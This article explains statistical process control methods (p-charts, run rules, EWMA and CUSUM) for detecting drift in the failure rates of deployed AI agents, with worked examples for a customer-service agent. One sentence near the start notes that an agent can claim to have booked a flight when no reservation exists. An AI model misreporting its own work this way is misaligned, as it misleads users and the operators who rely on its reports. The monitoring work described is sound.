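# Statistical process control for detecting drift in the reliability of deployed AI agents

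## Agents, reliability and the idea of a process in control

Statistical process control is a family of methods for deciding, from measurements taken over time, whether the process that produced them has changed. Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, developed its central ideas in the 1920s for factories that made telephone parts by the million, and set them out in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931). Operators of AI agents now face much the same problem. An agent's output varies from one use to the next, and operators grade some of it. When the grades are worse one week than the week before, they have to decide whether the agent has become less reliable or the difference is due to chance.

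An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as databases and payment systems. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats an agent as a model together with a harness, the surrounding program that passes inputs to the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. A customer-service agent might read a complaint, look up the order, check the refund policy, issue the refund and write back to the customer. A session is one complete run on one user's task, and it is the unit that the operator grades.

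The grader can be a person, a program or another language model. Programs are good at checking the final state of the environment, which matters because an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. In Anthropic's worked example of a refund request, one check tests whether the ticket is closed and the refund processed, another caps the conversation at ten turns, and a language model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution. The operator can require a session to pass every check, combine the results into a weighted score, or count the errors.

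A pass-or-fail grade is the easiest of these to chart, but it discards a lot of information. An agent that diagnosed the problem and verified the customer but never sent the refund gets the same grade as one that gave up at the first message. Pass-or-fail grades can be turned into a rate, and an agent's reliability is the rate at which it completes its sessions without failure, under whatever definition of failure the operator has chosen. If the operator tightens the cap from ten turns to eight, measured reliability may fall even though the agent hasn't changed.

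### Why reliability moves when nobody touches the code

Ordinary software mostly behaves the same way until somebody edits it. But an agent depends on parts that its operator may not own, often including a model that runs on a provider's servers and that the provider can change. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a paper on auditing the brands that language models recommend, cites work by Chen and colleagues in which the accuracy and style of ChatGPT's answers changed between snapshots while the version label stayed the same.

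Tools can also fail without an error message. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes a pipeline in which a profile service began to time out. The system substituted cached or default values, the records still had the right format, and the eligibility rules kept approving requests at full confidence despite missing fields. Wrong approvals rose for one group of requests while the logs showed no failures. In another case, a system with a limit of 100 to 150 milliseconds per decision switched under load to a simpler model and partial data, so it met its speed target but made worse decisions. These are one independent researcher's own accounts, without outside confirmation, and some of the systems sound more like automated decision pipelines than conversational agents. Still, the mechanism is plausible and could affect any agent that calls a tool.

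An agent's failure rate can also change because its users do. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for treating deployed language models as a problem of statistical process control, and lists model updates, shifting prompts, new user populations, changing document collections and hostile use as reasons their behaviour may change. When a shop starts selling abroad, its agent gets customs questions it never had before. The failure rate goes up, but it is debatable whether the agent has got worse. A change of grader raises the same doubt, and each case needs its own correction. Drift is a lasting change in the agent's underlying reliability, whatever its source.

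### Shewhart's two kinds of variation

Shewhart began with the exercise of writing the letter *a* repeatedly, trying to make each copy exactly like the first. No two match, and the writer could never list all the reasons. Yet the letters stay within a certain range, and one person's letters look different from another's. He concluded that even a controlled quality varies, and that it is controlled when past experience lets us predict, at least in terms of probability, the limits within which it will vary.

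Shewhart called the unknown influences behind that ordinary variation chance causes. An assignable cause lies outside this constant background, and an engineer can hope to find and remove it. In its control-chart standard, the standards body ASTM also calls these common causes and special causes, respectively, and later writing often uses those names. In *Quality Control Charts* (1926), Shewhart had already described a controlled product as one that varies from period to period by no more than chance causes can account for. A process in that state is in control even if it performs badly, as when an agent steadily fails half its sessions.

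Shewhart's first table of data, a year of monthly inspection results for two kinds of telephone apparatus, looks a good deal like an agent's record. In May, inspectors found 15 defective units among 498 of type A, and in February they found 3 among 99 of type B. Both rates were 3.0%, against averages of 1.1% for type A and just under 1% for type B. Shewhart's limits put two months of type A, including May, outside the range of chance, but no month of type B. With 99 units, a single defective one moves the rate by about a percentage point, so luck could easily produce the February figure, but it is much less likely to explain the May figure, which came from 498 units. An agent's failure rate likewise means little without the number of sessions used to calculate it.

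Shewhart thought such limits had to work in practice, because mathematics alone could not justify them. His evidence came from about thirty items used in the telephone plant. Between 1923–24 and late 1926, as engineers tracked down the causes of out-of-limit months, the share of results in control rose from 68% to 84% and the average defective rate fell from 1.4% to 0.8%. This before-and-after comparison had no untreated group, so other improvements may have helped. Shewhart himself called the evidence one-sided, since it showed that engineers could find causes for points outside the limits but not whether points inside had findable causes too.

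### A two-point loss in 200 sessions a day

Suppose the operator of a customer-service agent grades 200 sessions a day, and the agent fails 10% of them. Then something changes and it fails 12%. Nobody could see this change in a single conversation, but it adds four failures a day among the graded sessions, or about 120 a month.

If sessions fail independently of one another, the healthy agent has 20 failures on an average day, and the measured daily rate has a standard error (its typical distance from the true rate) of

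$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{200}} \approx 0.021,$$

or 2.1 percentage points. This is sampling noise: variation that arises only because the operator grades finitely many sessions. The loss of two points is slightly smaller than the noise in one day's figure. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, a review of control-chart practice, note that the field usually counts a shift of up to one standard error as small, and this one comes to 0.94.

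The two agents' daily failure counts overlap so much that one day's count is not enough to tell which agent produced it. The healthy agent has 24 or more failures, the worse agent's average, on about one day in five. The worse agent has 20 or fewer on about 23% of days, when it looks healthy.

Reacting to every bad day is not a solution, because failure counts vary by chance even when an agent's reliability has not changed. Suppose the healthy agent fails 27 sessions on Monday, the operator rewrites its instructions that night, and the count is lower on Tuesday. There was about a 93% chance of a lower count even without the rewrite. W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician who took up Shewhart's ideas, called this sort of adjustment to a stable process "tampering". The operator now believes that the new instructions worked, though they may well be worse than the old ones.

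### Baselines, alarms and delays

Monitoring compares new results with a record of normal behaviour, which comes from a stretch of data called the baseline period. Zwetsloot and colleagues treat this period as a separate phase, in which the analyst examines a fixed set of past data, searches for outliers and their causes, and estimates the normal rate. In the monitoring period that follows, new results arrive one by one and each may raise an alarm. The Amazon Web Services guidance *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* tells operators to build the baseline from early production data over a representative period, because live performance may differ from the thresholds they set for release.

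The baseline has sampling noise too. The example agent produces 2,800 graded sessions in two weeks, which gives a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so an agent that really fails 10% of the time can easily have a recorded baseline of 9.4%. Every later day will then look a little worse than it should.

Xie writes the alarm rule in a form general enough to cover all the usual methods. Each completed interaction yields a score $Z_t$, some formula combines the scores so far into a statistic $W_t$, and the alarm comes at the first moment when that statistic exceeds a limit $b$:

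$$\tau = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t(Z_1, \dots, Z_t) > b\}.$$

The same form applies when each $Z_t$ is a day's failure rate. The number $b$ is the control limit. If the process changes at time $\kappa$, an alarm before then is false. For a later alarm, the detection delay is the gap between $\kappa$ and the alarm time $\tau$, which an operator can count in sessions or days.

A higher limit means fewer false alarms but longer delays. A simple rule for the example agent is to raise an alarm on any day with 24 or more failures. This detects the rise to 12% after about two days on average, but it also raises a false alarm every five days while the agent is working normally, and a team that gets false alarms that often will soon stop reading them. With the threshold at 30 failures, false alarms come about once in 61 days, but the average delay grows to eight or nine days. More sophisticated rules can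 improve this trade-off using the same data, mainly by pooling evidence from several days, but they can't eliminate it.

A control chart is usually judged by its average run length, the mean number of observations before an alarm. If observations are independent and each has the same probability α of a false alarm, the average run length of an unchanged process is 1/α. In the standard case of normally distributed data and limits three standard deviations either side of the mean, α is 0.0027 and the average run length is about 370, according to *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a page by the statistics-software vendor SigmaXL. Zwetsloot and colleagues observe that most research uses 200 or 370, and advise practitioners to choose their own value based on the consequences of false and missed alarms.

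The average run length of 370 is measured in observations, so an operator who plots one point a day should expect a false alarm about once a year, and one who plots every hour should expect one about once a fortnight. The figure is a mean, so a false alarm can come much sooner, and the chance of one within the first 100 observations is about 24%. Zwetsloot and colleagues add that the measure makes most sense when an alarm stops the process, as it might on a production line. An operator with customers waiting, however, will often leave the agent running while somebody investigates.

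### Shifts, declines and dips

Reliability can fall suddenly or gradually. ASTM lists spikes, shifts and trends among the forms that a special cause can take, and all of them have counterparts in agents. If a provider replaces the model on a Monday and the failure rate goes from 10% to 12% and stays there, that is a sudden shift. If nobody updates the help articles that the agent reads, the rate might make the same climb over forty days instead. The expected count then rises by one failure every ten days, and the starting date is hard to identify even in hindsight.

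Unlike drift, a temporary dip in reliability ends without a repair to the agent. Suppose the payment service goes down one afternoon and 60 of the day's 200 graded sessions fail. That count is more than nine standard deviations above normal, so any daily check will catch it. But if the day is averaged with nine ordinary ones, the ten-day failure rate is 12%, the same as a lasting two-point loss would give. An operator who looks only at the average could mistake the outage for drift and spend a week investigating it.

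The choice of method depends on the kind of change the operator most wants to catch. Zwetsloot and colleagues report that methods combining past observations with the current one detect small lasting shifts sooner, while charts that use only the current observation usually do better on brief disturbances. They also report that most research has concentrated on lasting shifts.

### Testing before release and watching afterwards

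Developers test agents before release, usually on a fixed set of tasks with known answers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that such tests run mostly in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the conditions of real use. It draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, and lists detecting drift among the open problems.

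Monitoring a deployed agent also differs statistically from testing it before release. A 5% risk of a false verdict may be acceptable for a pre-release comparison that the developer makes once. If the developer repeats that comparison every day on an agent whose reliability has not changed, and the days are independent, it gives a false alarm every twenty days on average. Live sessions also have no answer key, so their grades are less certain. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness but still recommends production monitoring as the way to learn how agents really perform.

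As a compromise, the operator can keep running a fixed set of tasks that the agent has mastered, as Anthropic suggests, and treat any fall from a pass rate near 100% as a warning. Using the same tasks makes runs much easier to compare, but they will not include the customs questions from the shop's new foreign customers.

Mathematics can partly answer whether these methods can tell drift from noise in real agents. Theory gives exact false-alarm rates and detection delays if sessions behave as the proofs assume, but users who react to an agent's earlier answers already make the assumption of independence doubtful. Experimenters avoid this problem by introducing a change of known size and date into a stream of sessions and measuring how long a method takes to detect it, although an artificial change may not resemble real drift. Researchers can observe real changes by monitoring deployed systems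 for months, but they often have no reliable record of when or why those changes began. Incident reports can supply the date and cause, but only for failures that somebody noticed.

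## Control charts for failure rates

The usual chart for pass-or-fail grades is the p-chart, where p stands for the proportion of failures. Each day the operator plots that day's proportion and compares it with a centre line at the normal failure rate and a control limit on either side. An early handbook from Western Electric, a telephone equipment maker, lists p-charts among the three types commonly used on the shop floor.

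The limits come from adding up independent sessions. Score a failed session as 1 and a successful one as 0, so that each score has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. The variances of $n$ independent sessions add up to $np(1-p)$, and dividing the count by $n$ gives the day's failure rate a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. Three standard deviations either side of the centre line, the convention that University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* also follows, gives

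$$p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For the customer-service agent that fails 10% of 200 graded sessions a day, the standard deviation is 2.12 percentage points and the upper limit is 16.4%, so 33 failures in a day raise an alarm. The lower limit is 3.6%, or seven failures. A count that low may mean that the agent has improved or that the grader has stopped detecting failures. If the operator grades only 50 sessions on a Sunday, the upper limit for that day rises to 22.7%.

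The binomial distribution gives the exact chance of a false alarm on the upper side:

$$P(X \ge 33) = \sum_{k=33}^{200} \binom{200}{k}\, 0.10^k\, 0.90^{200-k} \approx 0.0029.$$

While the failure rate is unchanged, the average run length is the reciprocal of the daily chance of an alarm, about 343 days. If the failure rate rises to 12%, the daily chance of an alarm is 0.036 and the average delay is 27 days, by which time the agent has failed about 110 more graded sessions than it otherwise would have. The chart detects a rise to 15% in a little over three days on average, and it has about a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 20% on the first day.

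The figure of 343 is close to the textbook 370 mostly by coincidence. The textbook value counts alarms on both sides, and for normally distributed data the upper limit alone would give one false alarm in 741 days. Failure counts have a longer tail upwards than downwards, so the upper limit gives false alarms more than twice as often as that, while the lower limit gives one only about every five and a half years.

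An operator can avoid the problem by choosing the false-alarm probability first and then finding the failure count that matches it. SAS's *PCHART Statement* calls limits set this way probability limits. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) generalizes this approach. Each day's p-value is the chance that a healthy agent would do at least as badly as the deployed agent did that day, and the chart raises an alarm when the p-value is at most α. The chance of a false alarm within $m$ days is then at most $m\alpha$, even if the days depend on one another. This guarantee is weak over long periods, but it doesn't need the normal approximation.

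### Run rules

An agent might have 26, 28, 25, 19 and 27 failures on five successive days. None of these counts is near the three-sigma limit of about 33, but a healthy agent has 25 or more failures on only one day in seven, so four such days out of five are suspicious. Run rules raise an alarm on such patterns. The Western Electric rules, which the company published in 1956, add three patterns to the three-sigma limit: two of three consecutive points more than two standard deviations from the centre line, four of five more than one standard deviation from it, and eight in a row on one side of it. The points that count towards a pattern must all lie on the same side.

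*Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules* (1987) gives a way to calculate run lengths for such rules with a Markov chain. The idea is to list the recent histories that could still contribute to an alarm, write an equation for the expected waiting time from each, and solve them together. For eight days in a row, the history is simply the current number of consecutive days above the centre line. Let $u$ be the chance of 21 to 32 failures, $v$ the chance of 20 or fewer, and $c$ the chance of 33 or more. The equations then reduce to

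$$\text{average run length} = \frac{1-u^8}{c+v\,u^8}.$$

For the healthy agent $u$ is 0.438, $v$ is 0.559 and $c$ is 0.0029, which gives 272 days. Applying the same method to the other patterns, on the upper side only, gives these figures for the example:

| Alarm rule | Mean days to a false alarm | Increase in false-alarm rate | Mean days to notice 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 or more failures in a day | 343 | none | 27 |
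| Same, or two of three days with 29 or more | 249 | 38% | 17 |
| Same, or four of five days with 25 or more | 246 | 39% | 14 |
| Same, or eight days in a row with 21 or more | 272 | 26% | 16 |

Each added rule cuts the delay substantially, but so does lowering the limit. *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010) argues that a fair comparison needs equal false-alarm rates. The rates can't be matched exactly here because failures come in whole numbers, but lowering the daily limit to 32 gives a false alarm every 187 days and a delay of 18 days. The four-of-five rule gives fewer false alarms and a shorter delay, so for this agent the pattern adds information.

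Using the full set of Western Electric rules on a standard two-sided chart with normal data cuts the average run length from 370 points to about 92, which quadruples the rate of false alarms. NCSS's *P Charts*, a statistics-software manual, gives a similar warning for proportions.

SAS's *Standard Tests for Special Causes* is even more restrictive. Its recommended tests for p-charts leave out the two-of-three and four-of-five patterns, and include the test for a long run on one side of the centre line only if the distribution is nearly symmetric. The example agent's counts are close to symmetric, and the table uses exact binomial probabilities. With ten sessions a day, no count would fall in the zone just above the centre line, because two failures, the first count above the line, would already be more than one standard deviation above it.

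*Statistical process control for AI*, a marketing article from the vendor AgentSPC, recommends a run rule for detecting slow decay, such as an agent's document index going stale. The rule raises an alarm after six steadily rising or falling points. It is probably the wrong tool for this. In the forty-day climb described earlier, the expected count rises by a tenth of a failure per day, while chance moves the daily count by about four. Six daily counts rise in order by chance slightly less than once in 720 attempts, and a climb that slow makes this only about a fifth more likely.

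### Exponentially weighted averages

Run rules reduce each day's result to a zone and forget it after a few days. The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, instead keeps the full result and lets its influence fade. If $y_t$ is the failure rate on day $t$, the chart plots

$$z_t = \lambda y_t + (1-\lambda) z_{t-1},$$

starting from the baseline rate. The smoothing weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.1, today's result has a weight of 10%, yesterday's 9% and the day before's 8.1%. At λ = 1 the chart has no memory and becomes an ordinary Shewhart chart.

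Averaging makes the limits much tighter. If independent daily results have variance $\sigma^2$, the result from $j$ days ago contributes $\lambda^2(1-\lambda)^{2j}\sigma^2$. Summing this series over the $t$ days since the chart started gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(z_t) = \frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\left[1-(1-\lambda)^{2t}\right]\sigma^2,$$

and the bracket soon approaches 1 unless λ is small. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, calculated run lengths for a wide range of weights and limits. For λ = 0.1, limits at 2.814 standard deviations of $z_t$ give an average run length of 500. On the example agent this puts the upper limit at 11.4%, compared with 16.4% for single days.

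After the failure rate rises to 12%, the expected value of $z_t$ is $12 - 2(0.9)^t$ per cent, which reaches 11.4% after about eleven days. Interpolating in Lucas and Saccucci's table for a shift of 0.94 standard deviations also gives a mean delay of about eleven days. The EWMA therefore detects this rise in less than half the time the p-chart takes, and it gives fewer false alarms, even counting those on its lower side. Their tables assume normal data, which is a safer assumption for a weighted average of many days than for one day's count. For small samples, *A New p-Control Chart with Measurement Error Correction* (2022) computes the limit that achieves a chosen run length.

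The best weight depends on the size of the change. For the same false-alarm rate, Lucas and Saccucci report these mean delays, in observations:

| Shift in standard deviations | λ = 1 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 201 | 48.2 | 31.3 | 29.3 |
| 1 | 54.6 | 11.1 | 10.3 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

They advise choosing λ for the shift the operator most wants to detect, then checking the detection delays for shifts of other sizes. A λ of 0.1 is close to the best for the two-point loss, and setting it too high or too low delays detection by only a day or two.

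With a long memory, an outage can also look like drift again. A single day with 60 failures lifts $z_t$ from 10% to 12% and keeps it above its limit for four days, even if every later day is normal. Lucas and Saccucci suggest running a Shewhart chart alongside the EWMA to catch large shifts, and here its daily points would also show that the trouble lasted one day. Adding run rules to a chart with a memory looks less useful. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) tested this on cumulative sums, which pool past evidence in another way, and found no convincing reason to prefer the extra rules.

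Another weakness of the EWMA is that it can be slow to detect a failed repair. The operator resets it to 10% after the repair, so if the repair failed, the average has to rise to the upper limit again before the chart signals. Lucas and Saccucci propose a head start, which uses two averages, one starting halfway to the upper limit and the other halfway to the lower. In their worked example, with the process off target from the start, this brought the alarm forward from the sixth observation to the third.

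### An uncertain baseline

All these figures treat the 10% baseline as known. Jensen, Jones-Farmer and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of Parameter Estimation on Control Chart Properties*, note that many evaluations of control charts make the same assumption. Estimating the baseline from ten days of grading, or 2,000 sessions, gives a standard error of 0.67 percentage points. Thirty days of grading reduce it to 0.39.

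An error of that size matters even though the limit is 6.4 points above the centre line, because false alarms occur in the tail of the distribution, where moving the limit by one or two failures has a large effect. Suppose the ten baseline days contain 186 failures instead of the expected 200. The estimated rate is then 9.3%, the alarm comes at 31 failures, and the chart gives a false alarm every 105 days on average. Overestimating the rate makes the chart slower to detect a real rise. With 210 baseline failures, the alarm comes at 35, and the average delay in detecting a rise to 12% is 70 days.

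| Baseline | Chance of a false alarm every 105 days or more often | Chance of a delay of 70 days or longer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 16% | 24% |
| 30 days | 4% | 10% |

*A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) warns that estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even when the average run length goes up. For the example agent, the average run length across all possible ten-day baselines is roughly 800 days, more than double the nominal 343, because a few baselines give very high limits that almost never produce a false alarm. Yet the chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days rises from 8% to 11%.

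The same review describes a stricter criterion, which requires a minimum run length from all but a chosen fraction of possible baselines. To get a run length of at least 343 days from 90% of ten-day baselines, the operator has to raise the calculated alarm count by two failures. If the baseline is accurate, the alarm then comes at 35 failures, and the delay in detecting the two-point loss rises from 27 days to 70. A thirty-day baseline needs an increase of only one failure, which gives a delay of 43 days. Collecting baseline data for longer therefore shortens the detection delay under this criterion, provided the agent was stable during collection.

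The EWMA is more vulnerable to baseline error because its limit is only 1.4 points above the centre line. If a ten-day baseline is one standard error too low, the chart's average run length falls from 500 days to about 70. In *Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated*, Jones, Champ and Rigdon (2001) likewise found that estimation can produce many more false alarms and still reduce sensitivity to real changes. AgentSPC advises collecting 20 to 30 daily observations, which is reasonable for a plain p-chart on this agent but too few for an EWMA designed to catch small losses. *Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) recommends at least 100 baseline samples, though for a chart of variance rather than failure rate.

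Updating the baseline every day makes it more precise over time, but also absorbs drift into it. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) observe in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* that drift detectors in machine learning often use the average of all data so far as their reference, while quality control normally uses a target or a separate baseline period. After thirty days at a 10% failure rate and thirty at 12%, the running average is 11%, so comparing the current rate with it shows only half the increase. It is safer to add new data to the baseline only after checking that the agent was in control when it produced them.

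### Twenty charts at once

Operators rarely watch one number. They may chart refunds, deliveries and complaints separately, or track several kinds of failure. Suppose an operator has 20 such charts, each with 200 independent graded sessions a day and an alarm at 33 failures. Every chart gives a false alarm about once in 343 days, but the chance that at least one does so on a given day is

$$1-(1-0.0029)^{20} \approx 0.057,$$

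or about once in 18 days. The problem arises even with two charts. *Monitoring the Process Mean When Standards Are Unknown* lists simultaneous charting among the faults of a standard textbook scheme that monitors a mean and a range together.

Splitting a fixed number of graded sessions among several charts is worse. If the operator divides the original 200 sessions among 20 task types, each chart has ten sessions a day, and the three-sigma formula sets the alarm at four failures. A healthy agent reaches that count about once in 78 days on each chart, so the 20 charts together give a false alarm every four or five days. The split can still be worthwhile. If the failure rate on one task type jumps from 10% to 40%, that type's chart has about a 62% chance of detecting the change on the first day, while the overall failure rate rises only to 11.5%.

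Westgard (2025), in *When is it time to Wean yourself off Warning Rules?*, describes a clinical laboratory that runs over 900 control measurements a day with warnings set at two standard deviations. Its five technologists share about 100 warnings a day. This is one person's account of one laboratory, but Westgard notes that chance alone would produce about that many warnings.

The standard correction for running several charts is to divide the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of charts. For 20 p-charts with 200 sessions each, limiting the whole set to one false alarm in 343 days requires raising each chart's limit to 38 failures. A rise in the failure rate to 12% on one chart then takes an average of 356 days to detect, so the corrected p-chart is too slow to be useful for detecting small losses in reliability. The correction delays detection much less on an EWMA chart. In Lucas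 and Saccucci's tables, raising the average run length between false alarms from 500 to 5,000 observations increases the shortest achievable delay for a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.2 to 15.2 observations. Twenty independent charts with the longer run length would together give a false alarm about every 250 days.

An agent's control charts are seldom independent, because a change in the underlying model can affect all of them. If several failure rates rise together, a chart of the overall failure rate will usually show the change sooner than any of the individual charts.

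### Rare, critical failures

Critical failures, such as an agent sending one customer's records to another, matter far more than an unhelpful reply. Suppose they occur in 1 of every 1,000 sessions. With 200 graded sessions a day, the expected daily count is 0.2, and about 82% of days have no critical failures. The formula gives an upper limit of 1.5 failures, so two in a day raise an alarm. A healthy process would then produce a false alarm every 57 days on average, whereas the normal approximation predicts one every 741 days for the upper limit. Requiring three failures for an alarm lengthens the average interval to 882 days, and because failures are counted in whole numbers, no threshold gives an interval between 57 and 882 days. The lower limit is below zero, so the daily count can never fall below it to signal an improvement.

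Counting the sessions between failures avoids the empty days. If sessions fail independently with probability $p$, the number of sessions $G$ up to and including the next failure follows a geometric distribution:

$$P(G \le g) = 1-(1-p)^g.$$

The average gap between critical failures is $1/p$, here 1,000 sessions or five days, and a short gap is evidence that failures have become more frequent. If the operator raises an alarm whenever two critical failures occur within 13 sessions of each other, false alarms come every 387 days on average. But the method isn't very sensitive, because short gaps are common even when the failure rate hasn't changed. If the critical failure rate doubles to 2 in 1,000, an alarm takes 97 days on average.

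Charting the time taken for several failures to occur uses more evidence per point. The operator might count the sessions until five critical failures have occurred, then restart the count. The expected total is 5,000 sessions, and an alarm at 2,125 or fewer keeps the false-alarm rate at one in 387 days. The average delay in detecting a doubled failure rate falls to about 30 days. Even in a sudden burst, the chart can't signal until enough failures have occurred to complete the current group, so an operator would still investigate every critical failure individually.

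Estimating the baseline is harder here than choosing the chart. *The Unconditional Performance of Control Charts for Zero-Inflated Processes with Estimated Parameters* (2024) found that charts for data with excess zeros usually needed more than 1,000 baseline observations, and sometimes more than 5,000. It also notes that a small baseline may contain only zeros, which makes estimation impossible. For the example agent, a ten-day baseline has a 14% chance of containing no critical failures. A thirty-day baseline contains six on average, but about one in seven will contain three or fewer, so the estimated rate will be at most half the true rate. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the rate takes about 100 critical failures, or 500 days of grading.

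Grading more sessions therefore speeds up detection more than using a better formula. The five-failure chart's 30-day delay is the time it takes to grade about 6,000 sessions. If the agent handles 5,000 sessions a day and a program can check every one for misdirected records, the same chart will detect a doubled rate in just over a day.

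## Cumulative sums for small, lasting losses

An operator who can't grade more sessions can still choose how to combine the results from those already graded. An exponentially weighted average reduces the weight of old results at a fixed rate, regardless of whether the sessions succeeded. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) procedure, which the British statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, keeps all results since the agent last looked healthy and discards earlier ones. On the customer-service agent, it detects the rise from 10% to 12% in nine or ten days, about a third as long as the p-chart takes.

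### Scoring each session

Every session carries a little evidence for or against the claim that the failure rate has risen from $p_0 = 0.10$ to $p_1 = 0.12$. A failure is 0.12/0.10 = 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true, and a success is 0.88/0.90 = 0.978 times as likely. If sessions are independent these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add up. Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, give the score of session $t$ as

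$$L_t = \begin{cases} \ln\dfrac{p_1}{p_0} = +0.182 & \text{if it fails,} \\[2ex] \ln\dfrac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} = -0.022 & \text{if it succeeds.} \end{cases}$$

A failure counts for about eight successes because successes are common under either rate and therefore say little. Page's procedure adds the scores, but never lets the total fall below zero:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + L_t), \qquad C_0 = 0.$$

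The alarm comes when $C_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. Here are twenty sessions with two failures:

| Session | Result | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | −0.022 | 0 |
| 2 | failure | +0.182 | 0.182 |
| 3 | success | −0.022 | 0.160 |
| 4 | success | −0.022 | 0.137 |
| 5 | failure | +0.182 | 0.320 |
| 6 to 19 | 14 successes | −0.315 | 0.005 |
| 20 | success | −0.022 | 0 |

The chart detects a decline quickly mainly because its total cannot fall below zero. Without that floor, a healthy agent's total would fall by an average of 0.40 a day, reaching about −40 after a hundred days. If the agent then began failing 12% of its sessions, the total would rise by only 0.42 a day and take another 95 days to return to zero.

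Page got the floor from an older procedure, the sequential probability ratio test. That test adds up the same scores until the total crosses an upper limit, which favours the worse rate, or a lower limit, which favours the healthy rate. The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* explains that Page restarted the test whenever it favoured the healthy rate, and suggested zero as the lower limit. The chapter also shows that the restart provides an estimate of when the change began, namely the first session after the total was last at zero. An operator can compare that session's date with the release log.

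Mousavi and Reynolds describe how to make the arithmetic exact by shifting $p_1$ slightly until one failure cancels out a whole number of successes. With a $p_1$ of 12.3%, a failure scores +8 and a success scores −1, so the total after sessions 2 to 5 above becomes 8, 7, 6 and 14 points. The total tends to rise whenever the agent fails more than one session in nine (11.1%). The figures below use this points scale and start from a total of zero unless stated otherwise.

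### Setting the threshold

With whole points, the total before an alarm can take only the values 0 to $H-1$, where $H$ is the threshold, so the Markov-chain method used for run rules works here too. Let $E_i$ be the expected number of further sessions before an alarm when the total is $i$. One session later the total has either dropped by a point or risen by eight, so

$$E_i = 1 + (1-p)\,E_{\max(i-1,\,0)} + p\,E_{i+8}, \qquad E_j = 0 \text{ for } j \ge H.$$

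Solving these equations with $p = 0.10$ gives the mean time to a false alarm, and solving them with $p = 0.12$ gives the mean detection delay. A threshold of 200 points produces a false alarm every 70,000 sessions on average, or 350 days, compared with 343 days for the p-chart. It detects the rise to 12% after an average of 1,909 sessions, or 9.5 days, compared with 27 days for the p-chart. By the time of the alarm, the agent has failed about 38 extra graded sessions, compared with 110 under the p-chart.

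If the grader scores on a continuous scale, the total no longer moves in whole points. The usual remedy is to divide the range below the threshold into equal strips and treat every total within a strip as if it lay at the midpoint. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) takes this method from Brook and Evans. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) uses the same kind of approximation to set alarms for industrial sensors, because it is easier to implement than integral equations, the main alternative.

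For the example agent, the solution of the equations is very close to

$$E_0 \approx 417\,e^{0.0258H} - 10H - 416$$

when $p = 0.10$. The exponential is why the method works so well. Adding 27 points to the threshold roughly doubles the time between false alarms, yet it delays detection of the two-point loss by only 1.7 days. The operator can also tune the interval finely, since thresholds of 199 and 200 give 341 and 350 days, whereas the p-chart jumps from 187 days to 343 with nothing in between.

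The threshold can also be set without a computer. On the original logarithmic scale, a threshold of $h$ guarantees an average of at least $e^h$ sessions between false alarms. For an average of 70,000 sessions, $h = 11.2$, or 433 points. This threshold is much higher than necessary. False alarms would actually be about 400 years apart on average, and the detection delay would grow to 24 days, which removes nearly all of the advantage over the p-chart.

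Simulation is the easiest way to estimate the average run length when the chance of failure differs from session to session. The operator generates streams of healthy sessions, runs the chart on each until it gives an alarm, and averages the run lengths. The standard deviation of the run lengths is about equal to their mean, so 10,000 streams give an average with a standard error of about 1%.

The EWMA performs more like the cumulative sum than the p-chart does. With λ = 0.1 it detected the same loss in about eleven days, with a false alarm every 500 days. That figure includes alarms in both directions, so the interval for upper-side alarms alone is roughly 1,000 days. To match that interval, the cumulative sum needs 240 points and takes twelve days, so the two methods perform about equally well for this loss.

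Both the 350 days and the 9.5 days assume that the total starts at zero. When a change arrives in the middle of monitoring, a healthy agent has typically accumulated a few dozen points by chance, which shortens the average delay to about 8.6 days. A head start, as on the EWMA, also speeds up detection after a failed repair. If the total restarts at 100 points, half the threshold, the chart detects a failed repair in 6 days on average, while the mean time to the first false alarm only falls from 350 days to 331. Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues recommend this head start in *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM*. They report that the chemical company DuPont almost always used it in a system that ran more than 100,000 cumulative sums daily, the largest such system they know of.

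Saccucci and colleagues mainly address some researchers' claim that a cumulative sum based on the gaps between failures detects increases sooner than one based on individual sessions. They show that the two charts are the same except for a head start hidden in the gap version. Neither version helps much with the rare critical failures discussed earlier, which occur in 1 session in 1,000. With a false alarm every 387 days, a cumulative sum takes 31 days to detect a doubled rate, compared with about 30 for the simpler chart that waits for five failures.

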